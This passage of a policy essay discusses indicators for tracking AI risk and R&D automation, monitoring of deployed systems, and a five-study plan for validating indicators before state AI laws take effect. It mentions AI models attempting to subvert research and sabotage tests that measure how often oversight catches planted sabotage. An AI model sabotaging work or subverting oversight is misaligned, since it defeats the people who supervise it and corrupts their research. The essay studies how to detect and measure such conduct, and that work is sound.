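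Governments would set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. Chan and colleagues leave three metrics unassigned because their recommendations focus on relatively neglected measurements. They recommend AI's role in high-stakes decisions as one of the easiest starting points for tracking oversight but, somewhat inconsistently, rate its feasibility only low to moderate because companies would first have to define which decisions count.

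The metrics that are easiest to collect tend to be the least directly related to harm. For example, computing's share of research spending can be calculated from ordinary accounts, and a rising share may mean that AI is replacing researchers. But the share also rises when computing becomes more expensive, even if no research has been automated. If a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else, a 50% increase in the price of computing raises the share from 80% to about 86% when the company buys the same amount.

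Defects in AI-generated work are closer to harm, but harder to measure because people often write part of the work and may disagree about what counts as a defect. If AI produces much more work, the number of defects can rise even while the proportion of work with defects falls. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together, and would be particularly concerned if defects increased while AI was becoming more involved in high-stakes decisions.

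Most of the metrics are lagging indicators of automation, so a company may notice a problem only after it has become hard to reverse. Progress could also speed up suddenly with little change in the metrics. Suppose a project needs 100 days of human work, and AI almost instantly finishes any part it can automate. Automating 90 of those days makes the project ten times as fast. Automating nine of the remaining ten days makes it ten times as fast again, although the automated share rises only from 90% to 99%.

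Anthropic publishes its own index, and reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The index measures automation in real work, which scores on research tasks cannot. But Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the index could rise just because a newer model rated Claude's contribution more generously. An independent evaluator could check for this by having people and several AI models rate the same random sample of work from both months.

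Even an accurate 26% would not show whether risk had risen or fallen, because people might review the work Claude leads carefully or not at all. To use the index as an indicator of risk, a regulator would also need at least the defect rate, the level of review and the number of attempts at subversion. Companies would collect most of these data themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation to avoid government intervention, and suggest that independent organisations corroborate the results or run the surveys.

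### What the research agendas ask for

Several research agendas address these gaps, but none covers the whole problem. Ziosi and colleagues work through risk management from planning to mitigation. To keep the project manageable, they leave out monitoring and review, the stage at which an organisation would find out whether its safeguards had worked.

Ziosi and colleagues' classification of problems is still helpful for deciding who should do what. Some problems persist because scientists do not know the answer, some because practices in AI conflict with established standards, and others because organisations do not do what experts already agree on. Not knowing how test scores relate to real attacks is a problem of the first kind and needs experiments. Developers' failure to share data on how much people use their models is closer to the third kind, and more experiments would not fix it.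 Ziosi and colleagues also caution that a short list of problems in one area may only mean that few people have studied that area.

The Singapore Consensus calls for better risk assessment and more valid tests, but a valid test at release does not replace data on what happens afterwards.

The most detailed account of that later stage comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether a system works as intended, whether the service stays reliable, how people interact with it, security, compliance and large-scale effects on society.

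Participants often didn't know what to measure, and some asked whether anyone had established baselines. The correct answers needed to check a system's output may arrive late or never. Each incident database uses its own criteria, and companies have little incentive to report incidents that could embarrass them. Privacy law can also prevent companies from sharing activity logs. Participants also worried about the "streetlight effect", in which people study whatever has convenient data instead of what matters.

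Some harms may never appear in incident reports because they are spread thinly over thousands of people. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who ask how a reporting system could record a harm that nobody can observe in any one person. If an AI system slightly lowered the quality of advice to a million users, an analyst would need a survey or an experiment to detect it. Rao and colleagues do not rank such problems by importance, and the number of comments on a topic partly reflects who attended the workshops.

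Accounts of the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Measuring Up* conflict. *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (Horton, 2026) describes it as a warning that the British government cannot tell whether its oversight of AI works. *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026), written for the institute, discusses how to measure AI's effect on productivity in public services, and is probably the better guide to the institute's work. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* reports recommendations that researchers give ranges instead of single headline numbers, do more independent and longer studies, and build measurement into AI projects from the start. These recommendations would also suit research on risk.

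### Five studies, in order

Research that tests an indicator has its own value. In the example of the policy that costs 1.2 units, suppose the government doesn't know whether its indicator is right 80% or 50% of the time. If both are equally likely, the indicator is right 65% of the time on average and is worth 0.05 units. A study that revealed the true figure would raise this to 0.1 units, because the government would use the indicator if it were good and ignore it if it were no better than a coin toss. The study is therefore worth 0.05 units for one decision and 0.5 for ten similar ones. This favours testing indicators that many governments could use.

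The programme below prioritises data that nobody can recover later. This order is a judgement and does not appear in any of the research agendas.

| Study | Data | Method | Responsible body | Result that would disqualify the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baselines and exposure | Use, incidents and saved models from before each law | Two teams count the same records separately | State regulators, using definitions from NIST | The counts differ by more than the change that policymakers need to detect |
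| 2. Prediction of incidents | Scores at release, then a year of incidents and use | Predict incidents for products left out of the analysis | University researchers, with access through a regulator | Adding the score does not improve the predictions |
| 3. Precursor estimates | Confidential logs of near misses | Two panels separately estimate how close each came to disaster | A government AI testing institute | The panels rank the events very differently |
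| 4. Checks of risk models | Forecasts made in advance, then crime and insurance figures | Count how often the outcome falls in the forecast range | A national cybersecurity agency | Too few outcomes fall in the range, or a simple trend predicts better |
| 5. Planned evaluations | The baselines, plus suitable comparison groups | Publish the analysis plan before the law takes effect | The legislature's audit office | The analysis "detects" laws that did not exist |

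Baselines need to be measured first because New York's duties begin in January 2027 and the Illinois audits begin a year later. A baseline study would also show whether there are enough incidents to detect a change. An analyst needs about 280 independent incidents in the first year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in the incident rate, assuming a one-sided 5% test and equal use in both years. A state that expects 30 should combine its data with other states' or choose another indicator. If two teams count the same records and their totals differ by 30%, a 20% fall between years would be hard to believe.

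The next study could give results within about a year of the first scores. Studying 40 products instead of 12 developers would lower the correlation needed for significance from 0.58 to 0.31, though products built on the same model are not fully independent. Researchers should compare their predictions with a simple forecast based on last year's incidents and current use, because a score that only identifies popular products adds nothing to that forecast. A score that beats the forecast would still need to be validated as a surrogate.

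Near misses come third because analysts first need consistent records of them. Two of Chan and colleagues' metrics could supply part of the data. AI attempts to subvert real research would provide events to analyse, and the sabotage tests would help estimate how often the remaining safeguards fail. If oversight catches 90% of planted sabotage attempts, an analyst could start with a 10% failure rate for that safeguard and raise it if real attempts are likely to be subtler. If the two panels disagreed even about how to rank the near misses, their yearly totals would be of little use.

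Testing risk models requires several years of forecasts about frequent harms such as ransomware. Suppose researchers publish 20 independent forecasts, each with a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. If the ranges are accurate, about 18 should contain the true figure, and there is only about a 4% chance that 15 or fewer will. A result that low would be a good reason to stop using the model until somebody fixes it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a related check on conditional trees. From 2030, researchers could ask the same forecasters whether events changed their estimates as much as they had predicted.

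Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely within a few years could reasonably prioritize near misses over predicting ordinary incidents. Checking a model's ransomware forecasts also gives little evidence of how well it predicts loss of control, so passing those checks does not justify the same trust in its forecasts of catastrophes. If a model fails on ransomware, where data are plentiful, its forecasts of both deserve less trust.

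Planned evaluations come last because their results arrive last, but the planning has to start alongside work on the baselines. An evaluator should decide in advance on the comparison group for any natural experiment, the size of effect that matters and how long to wait. The evaluator can then test the analysis on earlier dates when no law came into force. If it finds an "effect" on many of those dates, either the indicator is too erratic for this purpose or the comparison group is unsuitable.

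Researchers should also check that an indicator changes when safety does. For example, a developer could turn on an effective fraud filter for a random half of its users and see whether the indicator improves for them. If it doesn't, the indicator is unlikely to detect the effect of a law that requires such filters. For catastrophic risks, the developer would have to run this check in a sealed test environment, so passing it would be weaker evidence.

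Before the law takes effect, its supporters and opponents should each write down which results would change their vote. If neither side can name such a result, the legislature should fund a different indicator.
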